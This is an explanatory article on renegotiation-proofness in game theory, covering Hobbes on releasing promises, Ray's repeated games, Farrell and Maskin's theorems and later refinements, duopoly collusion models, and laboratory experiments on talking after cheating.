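# Renegotiation-proofness: why commitments that every party wants to abandon unravel

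## Why a promise fails when everyone who could enforce it wants to drop it

Renegotiation-proofness is a concept from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide, and contract theory, the economics of agreements and incentives. A plan is renegotiation-proof if there is never a point at which all its parties would agree to replace it. A plan that fails this test can unravel without anyone breaking it, because the parties release each other once keeping it has become a burden to them all. Anyone who foresees this has no reason to rely on the plan in the first place.

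A teacher announces an exam so that the class will study. By the morning of the exam, the studying is over, the teacher faces a weekend of marking, and the class would happily go home. Economists call the time before a commitment has had its effect *ex ante*, and the time after, when keeping it would only burden the parties, *ex post*. Renegotiation means changing an agreed plan with the consent of everyone who must agree to the change. The teacher and class would renegotiate ex post and cancel the exam, and a class that expects this will not study.

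### The power of release

The puzzle is much older than game theory. In "Of Civil Laws", chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that a sovereign is not subject to the laws he makes. He reasoned that a ruler who can repeal any law that troubles him was already free of it, because "he that can bind, can release". For the same reason, Hobbes thought, nobody can have a binding obligation to himself alone. His earlier book *De Cive* had already explained that the same man owes the duty and has the power to cancel it.

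A promise between two people avoids this difficulty because the power to cancel it belongs to the promisee, not the promiser. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes gives two ways out of a covenant, performing it or being forgiven it. Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, likewise held that the promisee may annul a promise, and he found a difficulty where the promisee has died and can no longer grant release. Modern philosophers have mostly kept the rule. T. M. Scanlon's principle of fidelity, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), requires the promiser to perform unless the promisee agrees otherwise.

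But suppose two people hold each other's promises and both want out. Each can forgive the other, and the pair is then where Hobbes's solitary promiser was. Hobbes came close to this point himself. Contracts get their force from the consent of the people who make them, he wrote, and lose it by the same consent, though a single refusal keeps the obligation alive whatever the rest agree to do. (Economists call a party who refuses in this way a holdout.)

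Philosophers still argue over whether Hobbes was right about promises to oneself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alida Liberman holds that some such promises, including vows, are irrevocable, while other philosophers accept the release rule and try to explain the puzzle away. Game theorists ask what people will do rather than what they owe, so for their purposes a duty that survives release helps little if nobody acts on it.

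The release rule fits threats especially badly. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2015) imagines a boss who promises to fire an employee who is late once more to an important meeting. The employee is late again. Pruss observes that if the employee could now release the boss, the promise would have been pointless, and he explores the idea that the promisee cannot release the promisor from some promises. Many agreements rest on such threats, and the person threatened always wants release, so a threat is reliable only as long as the person making it still wants to carry it out.

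The usual picture of self-binding leaves out the case where everyone who could enforce a promise wants to drop it. Krzysztof Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, starts from a question he asks graduate students about the *Odyssey*, which is how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew block their own ears with wax and tie him to the mast. When he begs for release, they keep rowing. The arrangement works because the men who control the rope don't feel the temptation. Without the wax, the whole crew would want to steer for the rocks.

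Something similar holds for rulers. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Jon Elster (2009) quotes Spinoza's reply to the view that kings can always free themselves from their laws. Spinoza says that Persian kings could not repeal laws once established, and he cites the Book of Daniel. In that story, the king wants to spare Daniel from the lions, but his officials insist on the decree. If they had wanted to spare Daniel too, it is hard to see who would have enforced it.

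In private disputes, courts depend on the same division of interests. A landlord has a reason to sue a tenant who stops paying rent, but if the two agree to cancel the lease, neither will ask a court to enforce it.

### A game played twice

In his lecture notes *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Debraj Ray (2006) uses a game small enough to work through by hand. Two players play two rounds, and in each round they both choose A, B or C at the same time. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first, then player 2's.

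| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, the players cannot sustain 4 each by both playing A, because either one can switch to B and get 5, leaving the other with 0. Both playing B is stable and gives each player 3, since a player who switches alone gets 0. Both playing C is stable for the same reason, but gives each player only 1.

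Two rounds make a better plan possible. The players agree to choose A in the first round, then B in the second if both chose A, or C if either cheated. Without discounting, keeping to the plan brings 4 + 3 = 7 and cheating brings 5 + 1 = 6, so nobody cheats. More generally, let the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit of payoff received next period. Keeping to the plan then brings 4 + 3δ and cheating brings 5 + δ, so the plan holds whenever δ is at least one half. It is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no single player gains by departing from it, whatever has happened so far. This covers the punishment as well, since a player who expects the other to choose C can do no better than choose C.

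Suppose the players can talk again before the second round, after one of them has cheated, taking 5 and leaving the other with 0. Nothing they do now can change that. The plan calls for C, which pays 1 each, but both playing B would pay 3 each and is just as stable. Moving from C to B is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and neither worse off. Here both gain, and even the victim triples the coming payoff by forgiving, so they play B.

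The cheater therefore ends up with 5 + 3 = 8, compared with 7 for honesty. Greater patience does not change this, because 5 + 3δ exceeds 4 + 3δ for every δ. Both players can work this out before the first round, so neither will choose A. They play B in both rounds, and each gets a total of 6.

Each player ends up one unit worse off because they are both free to renegotiate in the second round. Yet they never do so. They play B in both rounds and nobody cheats, so there is nothing to forgive. A record of actual renegotiations would therefore not show the loss.

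In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), one of the papers that founded the theory, Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin traced the problem to subgame perfection, the test game theorists had been using to judge threats. It rules out punishments that one player would abandon alone but allows punishments that all the players would like to abandon together. Farrell and Maskin worked mainly on games with no last round, and they thought it inconsistent to suppose that people who believe cooperation is possible would give it up because one of them once cheated. They also pointed out that renegotiation pushes towards efficiency after the fact but limits the threats available beforehand.

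The better plan still fails if Ray's game lasts longer. The players will choose B in the last round whatever has happened, so they have no threat to use in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Over ten rounds without discounting, the plan backed by the threat of C would yield 4 in each of the first nine rounds and 3 in the last, for a total of 39, while players who can always talk get 30.

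Not every threat in a finite game collapses, however. Ray also describes a lender who chooses which of two projects a borrower may invest in. The lender earns the same interest on both, but one pays the borrower more. Insisting on the worse project after a default costs the lender nothing, so the lender has no reason of its own to relent. (A small side payment would presumably change that; Ray's model has none.)

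Suppose interest is 10 per cent and the fixed penalty for default is 110, so that in the final round the borrower will repay a loan of up to 100. If the better project earns the borrower 11 percentage points more than the worse one, the threat of losing it supports a loan of 110 one round earlier and 121 the round before that. But suppose the worse project can absorb only 115. When the loan is 121, insisting on the worse project would mean lending less, so the lender would lose interest too. Both sides would then want to waive the punishment, so the threat is not credible, and in the round before that the loan falls back to 100. Over four rounds, the loans are 100, 121, 110 and 100. In longer relationships the collapse recurs at intervals, even though nobody has defaulted.

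How much players lose from renegotiation therefore depends on the game. Benoit and Krishna (1993) found in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* that as the number of rounds grows, the payoffs that survive renegotiation converge either to a single point or to a connected part of the efficient frontier, the set of outcomes that no change could improve for everybody. In the second case, the players need not lose much when there are many rounds. Ray's three-by-three game is an example of the first case, where the payoffs converge to 3 for each player.

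Roger Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, warns against assuming that people will move to a better outcome just because they can talk. In his example, two people who treat each other as friends get 50 each, and two who are aggressive get 20 each. Someone who is friendly to an aggressive partner gets 0. Both patterns are stable, and Myerson thinks a group can stay in the bad one for cultural reasons until someone with recognised authority shifts everyone's expectations at once. Ray's punishment has the same structure, since a player who moves from C to B alone falls from 1 to 0. If bitterness after cheating keeps both players expecting C, the threat is credible and the players can again get 4 each. So the unravelling argument works only if the players trust each other to drop the punishment together, as well as both preferring to drop it.

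### Foreseen temptation, new information and harm to outsiders

People often abandon agreements by mutual consent, usually without harm. Ray's players differ in that they knew before the first round that they would be tempted to renegotiate after any cheating, since both would prefer 3 to 1. They learn nothing new later. Without discounting, each would give up as much as one unit of payoff in advance to lose the power to renegotiate.

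Suppose two firms agree to build a factory and then discover that the ground will not bear the weight. Both agree to drop the plan and are relieved, as when a commitment unravels, but here they would have said at the signing that they would stop if the ground was bad. Release gives them what they would have chosen in advance, and the prospect of it makes signing more attractive. Hobbes made a related distinction when he discussed fear that the other side will not perform. He argued that only a new fact, arising after the covenant, can excuse a party for that reason, since what did not prevent the promise should not prevent the performance.

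A shared temptation to drop a promise is harder to distinguish from new information in practice than by definition, because parties who share the temptation have good reason to describe it as news. Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, remarked that a negotiator who wants to concede needs an excuse, preferably a reinterpretation of the original commitment that the opponent finds persuasive. When both sides want the same excuse, neither will challenge it.

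A deal can also suit its parties from beginning to end and still harm someone else. Two landowners who have undertaken to maintain a flood wall might agree to let it crumble and share the savings. If only the village downstream will flood, the change is a Pareto improvement for the two of them. The village is an outsider, meaning someone affected by a commitment who has no say in whether it changes. Hobbes allowed private men to forgive each other's debts but not robberies, because he held that a robbery also injures the commonwealth. Unlike Ray's players, the landowners are not harmed by their own failure to keep a commitment, and they would see no value in binding themselves. Protecting the village means giving it, or someone acting for it, the power to refuse the change.

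Outsiders sometimes want the commitment to fail. If Ray's two players are rival sellers and A stands for a high price, their customers are better off when the plan unravels.

### Burned bridges and signed agreements

Ray's players could still renegotiate even if they signed a contract to play C after any cheating and included a clause forbidding amendment. Together they could cancel the whole contract, including that clause, and courts generally refuse to enforce such bans.

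An agreement has force only while somebody would insist on it, so it fails when the last such person gives way. An army that burns the bridge behind it remains committed even if every soldier and general later wants to retreat, because their consent cannot restore the bridge. Schelling used this image for a class of bargaining tactics whose essence is a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

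Schelling described a commitment that looks irreversible but can be undone. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the seller the bet. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. The third party does better to take the money. In Schelling's terms, the bet created a "transfer cost" rather than a "real cost", because the $5,000 would go to someone who can agree to give it up. Burning a bridge creates a real cost, which no one can be paid to waive.

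Bringing in a third party shifts the negotiation to a new person, so the promise's strength depends on how hard that person is to reach and persuade. Schelling suggested making bets with many people, so that gathering them all would be too difficult. He also imagined firms that specialise in holding such claims and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. Such a firm's interests would differ from those of the other parties, as the crew's differed from those of Ulysses. It would turn down a profitable offer to release someone from a promise because accepting would ruin its future business.

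Irreversible acts also prevent sensible changes of plan. Burning a bridge to prevent a panicked retreat leaves an army unable to withdraw even if the enemy turns out to be twice the expected size. Schelling saw a similar danger in bargaining, where a party may commit itself to a position that the other side cannot accept, and both then lose the deal.

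## Two rivals who punish each other's cheating

In Ray's two-round game, the players forgave cheating because the only punishment they had hurt the victim as much as the cheater. A relationship with no last round offers more punishments, including some that the victim profits from. Game theorists usually study it through the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Ray's notes have a version with these payoffs:

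| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two sellers have agreed to charge a high price. Cooperating means charging that price, and defecting means undercutting it. A seller earns one unit more by undercutting than by cooperating, whatever the rival does, so in a single round both undercut and get 1 each instead of the 2 each they would get by cooperating. The sellers don't have to live forever, as long as they never know that a round is the last. The discount factor δ can then include the chance that the business ends.

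### Grim trigger

The best-known way to sustain the high price is grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until someone cheats and never cooperating again. Permanent cooperation is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which sums to 2/(1 − δ). A seller who cheats gets 3 at once and 1 in every later round, worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cheating therefore does not pay if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so grim trigger works when δ is at least 1/2. It is also subgame-perfect, because once the price war has started, a seller who went back to the high price alone would see its payoff fall from 1 to 0.

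However, returning to cooperation would raise both sellers' payoffs from 1 to 2 in every round. If they return straight after the cheating, the cheater gets 3 once and 2 in every later round, compared with 2 in every round for staying honest. Cheating is then more profitable at every value of δ, so grim trigger fails just as the threat of C did.

### A punishment that the victim wants to carry out

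The sellers could instead agree that, in the round after one of them cheats, the cheater charges the high price while the victim undercuts and takes the customers. The cheater gets 0 in that round, the victim gets 3, and both then return to the high price. If the cheater undercuts during the punishment, it starts again in the next round. This is a compensating punishment, one that costs the cheater and pays the punisher.

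| Choice | This round | Next round | Each later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the agreement | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cheat, then accept the punishment | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Accept the punishment now | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Refuse it now, accept it next round | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Punish a cheater | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Waive the punishment | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Cheating gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so it does not pay if 2δ ≥ 1, which again means that δ must be at least 1/2. Refusing the punishment also gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so the same condition rules it out. (Checking one departure at a time is enough. By a standard result, if no single departure pays, no series of them does.)

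This plan differs from grim trigger because the victim prefers to carry out the punishment. The victim gets 3 in a round of punishment but would get only 2 by waiving it. The cheater would gladly be let off, but the victim won't give the consent this requires.

One bad round deters cheating as well as an endless price war. The two punishments can be compared by multiplying the discounted total of each stream of payoffs by 1 − δ, which gives an average per round. From the start of the single-round punishment, the cheater averages 2δ and the victim averages 3 − δ. When δ is 1/2, the cheater averages 1, the same as in a permanent price war. For more patient sellers, the single round is the milder punishment, but they also need less deterring.

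Eric van Damme showed that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma survives renegotiation for exactly the discount factors that make it subgame-perfect. In a reply titled *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) acknowledged that notes one of them had circulated in 1983–84 contained a mistaken claim about the game.

The plan works only if the sellers agree about who cheated and the cheater holds the high price while the rival takes the customers. If each seller believes that the other cheated, both will undercut and wait for the other to hold the high price.

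### The general condition

Farrell and Maskin turned this reasoning into a test. A continuation is whatever remains of an equilibrium after a given history of play. They call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is strictly better for both players than another. Grim trigger fails because it gives each player 2 if nobody has cheated and 1 after someone has. The compensating punishment passes because its average payoffs are (2, 2), (2δ, 3 − δ) or (3 − δ, 2δ), depending on who, if anyone, has just cheated, and none of these pairs is better for both players than another.

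Undercutting forever, whatever happens, is also weakly renegotiation-proof. The plan has only one continuation, so the rivals have nothing better within it to switch to. Every game of this kind therefore has at least one weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium, but the players may do badly in it.

Farrell and Maskin then worked out which average payoffs patient players can reach. Let g₁(a) and g₂(a) be the players' payoffs in one round from a pair of actions a, which may involve randomising. Let c₁(a) be the most that player 1 could get in that round by switching to another action while player 2 sticks to a, and define c₂(a) in the same way. Now take average payoffs v₁ and v₂ that are feasible and that give each player more than the other could hold them down to. Their Theorem 1 states that these payoffs are weakly renegotiation-proof for every δ close enough to 1 if there are action pairs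 a¹ and a² such that

c₁(a¹) < v₁ and g₂(a¹) ≥ v₂,

c₂(a²) < v₂ and g₁(a²) ≥ v₁.

Conversely, if the payoffs are weakly renegotiation-proof for some δ below 1, such pairs must exist, except that "<" may weaken to "≤".

The action pair a¹ punishes player 1. Player 1 must get less from it than from the agreement, even when responding as well as possible, and player 2 must get at least as much from punishing as from the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, player 1 cooperates during the punishment while player 2 defects. The most player 1 can get against this defection, c₁(a¹), is 1, and player 2's payoff, g₂(a¹), is 3. Any feasible agreement that gives both players more than 1 meets the conditions. Renegotiation therefore does not rule out any agreement that patient players could otherwise have sustained in this game.

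To prove that the conditions suffice, Farrell and Maskin build a longer version of the sellers' plan. The players follow the agreement until one cheats. If player 1 cheats, they play a¹ for a fixed number of rounds, enough to cancel the gain from cheating, and then return to the agreement. If player 1 resists, the count starts again. If player 2 fails to punish, player 2's punishment begins. Throughout player 1's punishment, player 1 expects less than under the agreement and player 2 expects at least as much, so they never both want to return to it early.

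The proof of the converse starts from the continuation that is worst for player 1. Player 2 must do at least as well there as under the agreement, or both players would want to return to the agreement. Player 1 must also be unable to gain by resisting in the first round of this continuation, because there is no harsher one to threaten him with. The actions in that round are the a¹ in the theorem.

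### A gap in the proof

*A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (Günther, 2017) identifies a mistake in the argument that the conditions suffice. The mistake concerns agreements whose payoffs no single pair of actions can produce. To get those payoffs, the players have to vary their actions over time, with some rounds favouring one player and some the other. The rest of the sequence must never be better for both players from one date than from another, or they would want to jump ahead to the better date.

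Farrell and Maskin drew a line from the payoffs of a¹ through the agreed payoffs. They assumed that the players could reach some point on the far side by randomising independently, or that the same construction would work starting from a². Günther found a game with two actions for each player where both constructions fail, because some mixtures of outcomes require a shared coin toss and the players have only private ones. His example refutes this step of the proof but not the theorem. The agreement in it is still renegotiation-proof, because a different punishment for player 1 makes the construction work.

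The replacement offered by Günther and his co-authors changed between versions. In 2017, Günther maintained that the original conditions suffice and gave a longer proof. The later versions, Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2018) and Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), have almost the same title but give a proof with "slightly more demanding sufficient conditions". The 2019 version appeared in the journal that had published the original article and is safer to rely on, so it is doubtful whether the original conditions are always enough.

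The mistake affects only one direction of the theorem, so the converse still holds. The original conditions are also still sufficient whenever a single pair of actions produces the agreed payoffs, as mutual cooperation does in the prisoner's dilemma. Ray's notes prove this case. If the players can toss a shared coin, the disputed step becomes trivial.

### Firms that share a market

Punishing a rival profitably is harder in most markets. Farrell and Maskin studied two firms that have no costs and sell at a price equal to 2 minus their total output. A monopolist would produce 1 unit and earn 1, so the two firms can earn at most 1 together. Without renegotiation, sufficiently patient firms could sustain any division of that profit that gives each a positive share.

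In a Cournot duopoly, where firms choose quantities, renegotiation means that each firm must get more than 1/9 of the joint profit. Suppose firm 1's share is exactly 1/9. To punish it, firm 2 can produce 4/3 while firm 1 produces nothing. The price falls to 2/3, and firm 2 earns 8/9, the same as its agreed share. If firm 1 resisted by selling 1/3, it would earn 1/9. If firm 1's share were any smaller, firm 2 would have to produce even more for the punishment to work. It would then earn less than under the agreement, and both firms would want to call off the punishment.

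In a Bertrand duopoly, where firms choose prices and customers buy from the cheaper one, punishment is harder still. If the punisher sets a price that earns it a good profit, the cheater can charge slightly less and take nearly all of that profit. Punishing either firm in this way works only if that firm's agreed profit is larger than its rival's, which cannot be true of both firms. So if firms must punish with fixed prices, no agreement with positive profits survives renegotiation.

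The punisher can do better by drawing its price at random, so that the cheater cannot tell how far to undercut. Farrell and Maskin calculated that the firms can then share the full monopoly profit if each gets more than about 0.318 of it. This assumes that a firm can later check how its rival randomised as well as the price that came up. *From self-enforcing agreements to self-sustaining norms* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2017) gives an example of a game in which every efficient weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium disappears when players cannot check how others randomised.

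The result for fixed prices depends on firms being able to undercut each other by arbitrarily small amounts. Andersson and Wengström (2007) showed in *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies* that if prices move in steps, weak renegotiation-proofness rules out no relevant outcome. Suppose each firm's agreed profit is 1/2. The punisher can choose the lowest allowed price at which serving the whole market earns at least 1/2. A cheater who undercuts that price by one step earns less than 1/2. If the steps are small, the cheater earns only slightly less than 1/2, so this punishment deters only very patient firms.

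Farrell and Maskin also found a variant of stone-paper-scissors in which the players can sustain only what they would do in a single round. The winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they tie. Taking turns winning would give each player about 1/2 on average, but they can sustain only 1/3, because the player being punished can always find a reply that earns at least as much as the punisher gets. However, in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Evans and Maskin (1989) proved that almost every two-player game with finitely many actions has an efficient, weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium if the players are sufficiently patient. Slightly changing the payoffs in the stone-paper-scissors game is enough to produce one.

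### A player who already has everything

The punisher must not lose by punishing, so how the agreement divides the gains matters. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) study a politician who depends on a permanent official for information. The official wants somewhat different policies and may distort the information. The politician could threaten to ignore all advice after a single lie, but that would hurt them both, and they would soon agree to start again.

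The politician would most like the official to tell the truth and then to use the information however the politician wants. Kivinen and Kuzmics show that no weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium comes close to that outcome. Theorem 1 suggests why. A punishment for lying would have to leave the politician at least as well off as the agreement does, and the agreement already gives the politician the maximum. Only the agreed behaviour gives the politician that much, and it does not punish the official.

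The politician therefore has to give something up. In one solution, the official tells the truth and the politician adopts a compromise policy. The politician can then punish lying by refusing to compromise for a while, which the politician would enjoy. In one version of the model, the politician's best attainable payoff falls as the official's bias grows. Without renegotiation, the bias would not affect that payoff.

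### A punisher who does not care either way

The lender in Ray's example is indifferent between the two projects, and the threat of the worse one holds only because Ray requires both players to strictly gain before they can renegotiate. His formulas show how often the threat fails.

Let π be the penalty for default, r the interest rate, and α and β the borrower's returns on the better and worse projects. In the last round, the borrower will repay up to ℓ₀ = π/(1 + r). One round earlier, a defaulter would also lose the difference between the projects on the final loan, (α − β)ℓ₀, so the lender can safely lend

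ℓ₁ = ℓ₀ + (α − β)ℓ₀/(1 + r).

Each round back from the end multiplies the loan by 1 + (α − β)/(1 + r), until the loan is larger than the worse project can absorb. In the round before that, the safe loan is ℓ₀ again.

In the earlier numerical example, the factor was 1.1 and the worse project could absorb 115, so the cycle took three rounds. If it could absorb 200, the cycle would take nine. The loan would shrink from about 214 to 100 and then jump back to 214.

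Cycles can also arise when there is no last round. B. Douglas Bernheim and Ray developed a theory of renegotiation at the same time as Farrell and Maskin. Farrell and Maskin report that Bernheim and Ray applied their theory to the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that, for some intermediate discount factors, only cyclical behaviour met its standard.

### Rival definitions

Weak renegotiation-proofness compares a plan only with itself. A permanent price war between two sellers passes the test, even if both know of a stable plan that would pay them twice as much. According to Kivinen and Kuzmics, few dispute that a credible plan must pass it, but theorists disagree about what else to require.

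Farrell and Maskin proposed a stronger test. An equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof if it is weakly so and at no point would both players do strictly better by switching to another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. The permanent price war fails this test when the sellers are patient. The compensating punishment passes, because even during the punishment no feasible outcome is better for both players. In the Cournot duopoly, the range of workable shares narrows to between a quarter and three quarters.

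Such an equilibrium may not exist. There is none in the Bertrand duopoly with patient firms, because whatever the firms agree on, at some point they would both prefer a different agreement that passes the weak test. Farrell and Maskin admitted that their stronger test may be too strict, since the agreement that tempts the firms away may not be credible either. The result therefore doesn't show that every Bertrand cartel must collapse.

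Bernheim and Ray built that doubt into their definition. Two players who reach an unpleasant part of plan P may notice that plan Q offers both of them more. They may still stay with P if Q has unpleasant parts of its own that would make them want to switch again, perhaps through several other plans, until they were back at P. A plan can therefore meet Bernheim and Ray's definition even when another plan would give both players more at that point, and at least one set of such plans always exists. Farrell and Maskin found this reasoning less convincing where Q would pass the same test.

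David Pearce went further and allowed punishments that hurt everyone. In his theory, players reject a plan only if some alternative is better for both, even at the alternative's worst moment. Two firms in a price war may see that any replacement cartel would also need price wars to hold it together. Calling off this price war would mean giving up the threat that the next cartel depends on. Pearce showed that the loss from renegotiation shrinks to zero as players become more patient. With Dilip Abreu and Ennio Stacchetti, he later developed a related idea for symmetric games, where a player can object to harsh treatment only by pointing to a plan under which no one ever fares so badly. Grim trigger is open to that objection when δ is above 1/2, because under the compensating punishment nobody's average ever falls as low as 1.

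The disagreement is partly about what people believe when they forgive. Farrell and Maskin's players treat each temptation to forgive as if it had no bearing on later ones, so they drop any punishment that hurts them both. Pearce's players see that they will face the same temptation again, and that if they give in now, they will give in then too. If people reason as Pearce's players do, it is far from inevitable that they will agree to abandon a punishment. But two firms losing money in a price war may not be so far-sighted.

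Peter DeMarzo and Geir Asheim questioned whether a new agreement replaces the old one. In both their theories, any player can insist at any time on going back to the original plan. Farrell and Maskin describe a consequence of Asheim's version. After player 1 cheats, the two agree to skip the punishment. Player 2 then cheats and demands a return to the original rules. Under those rules, both players have failed to carry out the punishment, and a joint failure has no penalty. Player 1 can foresee this and may prefer to take the punishment rather than rely on an agreement that player 2 can undo.

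### When asking for forgiveness is an offence

Safronov and Strulovici model the negotiation itself, which all these definitions leave out. At the end of a round, one player may get the chance to propose a new plan, and they play it if the other accepts. The players' norms cover how to respond to proposals as well as to cheating.

This can deter an offer that both players would like accepted. Suppose Ann and Bob are playing the prisoner's dilemma, and after some cheating their norm puts them in a pattern that gives each an average of 1.5. They would both rather cooperate and get 2. But under the norm, if Bob proposes this and Ann refuses, she may undercut him in two rounds out of every five while they cooperate in the rest. Ann would then average 2.4, more than the 2 she would get by accepting, so she would refuse. Bob would average only 1.2, less than the 1.5 he gets by keeping quiet. The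 same rule applies if Ann makes the proposal, so neither ever does.

Safronov and Strulovici argue that a proposal to scrap the rule about proposals is itself a proposal, so the norm can deter it in the same way. They find that in the prisoner's dilemma, sufficiently patient players can sustain every payoff they could have sustained if renegotiation were impossible, including wasteful ones. A norm that stops people from abandoning a useful punishment can also trap them in a pointless one. Safronov and Strulovici suggest that a dictator might deter rebellion by having citizens reject and punish anyone who proposes it.

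The method works only if the players' interests conflict, because some outcome must reward the person who refuses. In a game of pure coordination, the same outcome is best for everyone, so nobody can gain by turning it down. Ray's two-round game has this problem in the last round, where no stable outcome gives either player more than the 3 they get by forgiving. Even where the method could work, it requires people to treat a peace offer as an offence. That is easy to imagine under a dictatorship, but harder between two sellers who are tired of a price war.

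David Miller and Joel Watson (2013), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Bargaining*, rule out such norms by assumption. In their theory, players bargain in every round and can pay each other. If the talks fail, what happens next cannot depend on who made them fail, so Ann could not earn a reward by refusing Bob's offer. The players' earlier actions can still affect what happens without a deal, and therefore who has the stronger position in the talks.

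The sellers' compensating punishment shows how this might work. During the punishment round, the cheater gets 0 and the victim gets 3, but they would have 4 to share if they cooperated. The victim will agree to waive the punishment for any payment above 1, and the cheater will pay up to 2. If they split the difference, the cheater pays 1.5 and they return to the high price immediately. Cheating gains a seller 1 now and costs 1.5 in the next round, so the sellers stay honest if δ is at least 2/3, compared with 1/2 when they cannot pay each other.

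Here the parties always waive the punishment, but the agreement can survive because the cheater must pay for the waiver. The outcome depends heavily on who bargains better. If the cheater could negotiate the price down to 1, cheating would be profitable for every δ below 1.

*Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov 2025) summarises newer work in which Safronov and Strulovici assume that players return to full cooperation whenever they get to negotiate. The players also negotiate as often as they can without making cheating worthwhile, so a price war lasts only as long as deterrence requires. Renegotiation makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, which needs no wasteful punishment. In a class of games that do need it, such as a price-setting cartel, the model predicts essentially one division of the profits, in which each player's payoff is proportional to what they could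 gain by cheating. A cartel member might therefore invest in cheaper production mainly to increase its own temptation to cheat. Partners in a joint project have the opposite incentive, because one who finds a cheaper way to contribute has less to gain by shirking and so ends up with a smaller payoff.

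## What people do in experiments when they can talk again after cheating

If the unravelling argument is right, people who can talk after someone has cheated will drop a punishment that would hurt them all, and people who expect this will cheat more readily. Economists have tested both predictions by paying people to play two-stage games much like Ray's, with and without a chance to talk between the stages.

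### Two experiments with opposite results

In *Credible Communication and Cooperation*, Andersson and Wengström (2012) used a game in which players can sustain cooperation in the first stage by threatening to punish cheating in the second. Some players could exchange messages only before the game, while others could also do so between the stages.

When players could not talk again later, those who sent or received a message before the game were more likely to cooperate. These opening messages had a significantly smaller effect when later talk was possible. In his doctoral thesis, *Bargaining and Communication in Games*, Andersson (2008) also reports that players cooperated less in the first stage if they could talk between the stages, which he saw as "some support" for the theory. Andersson and Wengström's 2011 working paper, which has the same title as the article, found that opening messages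 had a significant effect only when players could not talk later. The published result is stronger evidence because it compares the two effects directly.

In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) found that players cooperated more when they could talk again. Their subjects were 346 undergraduates at Case Western Reserve University. Each pair were in effect rival sellers who chose a low, medium or high price in each of two stages, though the instructions labeled the choices only with letters. The table gives a seller's own payoff.

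| Own price | Stage 1, rival low | Stage 1, rival medium | Stage 1, rival high | Stage 2, rival low | Stage 2, rival medium | Stage 2, rival high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 54 | 54 | 30 | 56 | 56 |
| Medium | −24 | 45 | 114 | 4 | 90 | 96 |
| High | −24 | −24 | 60 | 4 | 4 | 120 |

In the first stage, only a pair of low prices is stable, because a seller gains by undercutting any higher price. In the second stage, any pair of matching prices is stable. Cooper and Kühn derived the second-stage payoffs from the future profits of an endless price-setting game with a discount factor of 2/3, so the low price in that stage represents a permanent price war.

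Two sellers who charge the high price in both stages get 60 + 120 = 180 each. A seller who cheats by charging the medium price in the first stage gets 114 in that stage. If both then charge the low price, the cheater's total is 114 + 30 = 144, which is less than 180. Charging the medium price instead is too mild a punishment to deter cheating, since the cheater gets 114 + 90 = 204. If the victim forgives and both charge the high price, the cheater gets 114 + 120 = 234. According to the theory, sellers who can talk between the stages will always agree on the high price for the second, so neither will risk charging more than the low price in the first. Each then gets 15 + 120 = 135.

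Cooper and Kühn planned 20 of these games for every subject, each with a new partner drawn at random. The subjects played the first ten in silence, and by the tenth only 4 per cent chose the high price in the first stage. They were then split into five groups with different rules for the remaining games. One group stayed silent. Two groups chose messages from a fixed menu before each game, and one of these menus let players propose what to do in the second stage if the partner did not follow the plan. The last two groups could type whatever they liked, one only before the game and the other also between the stages.

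In an online appendix, Cooper and Kühn give the choices game by game. These are the percentages choosing the high price in the first stage:

| Rules from the 11th game | Subjects | 11th game | 16th game | 20th game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 64 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Fixed messages about stage 1 | 68 | 37 | 10 | 4 |
| Fixed messages about both stages | 74 | 49 | 20 | 12 |
| Chat before the game | 64 | 70 | 53 | 72 |
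| Chat before the game and between stages | 76 | 82 | 80 | 88 |

Two of the three sessions with a second chat ran out of time, one after 16 games and the other after 18, so the 88 per cent in the bottom row comes from only 24 people. By the 16th game, the last that all the subjects played, 80 per cent of those who could talk again were cooperating, compared with 53 per cent of those who could chat only beforehand.

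### Forgiveness without more cheating

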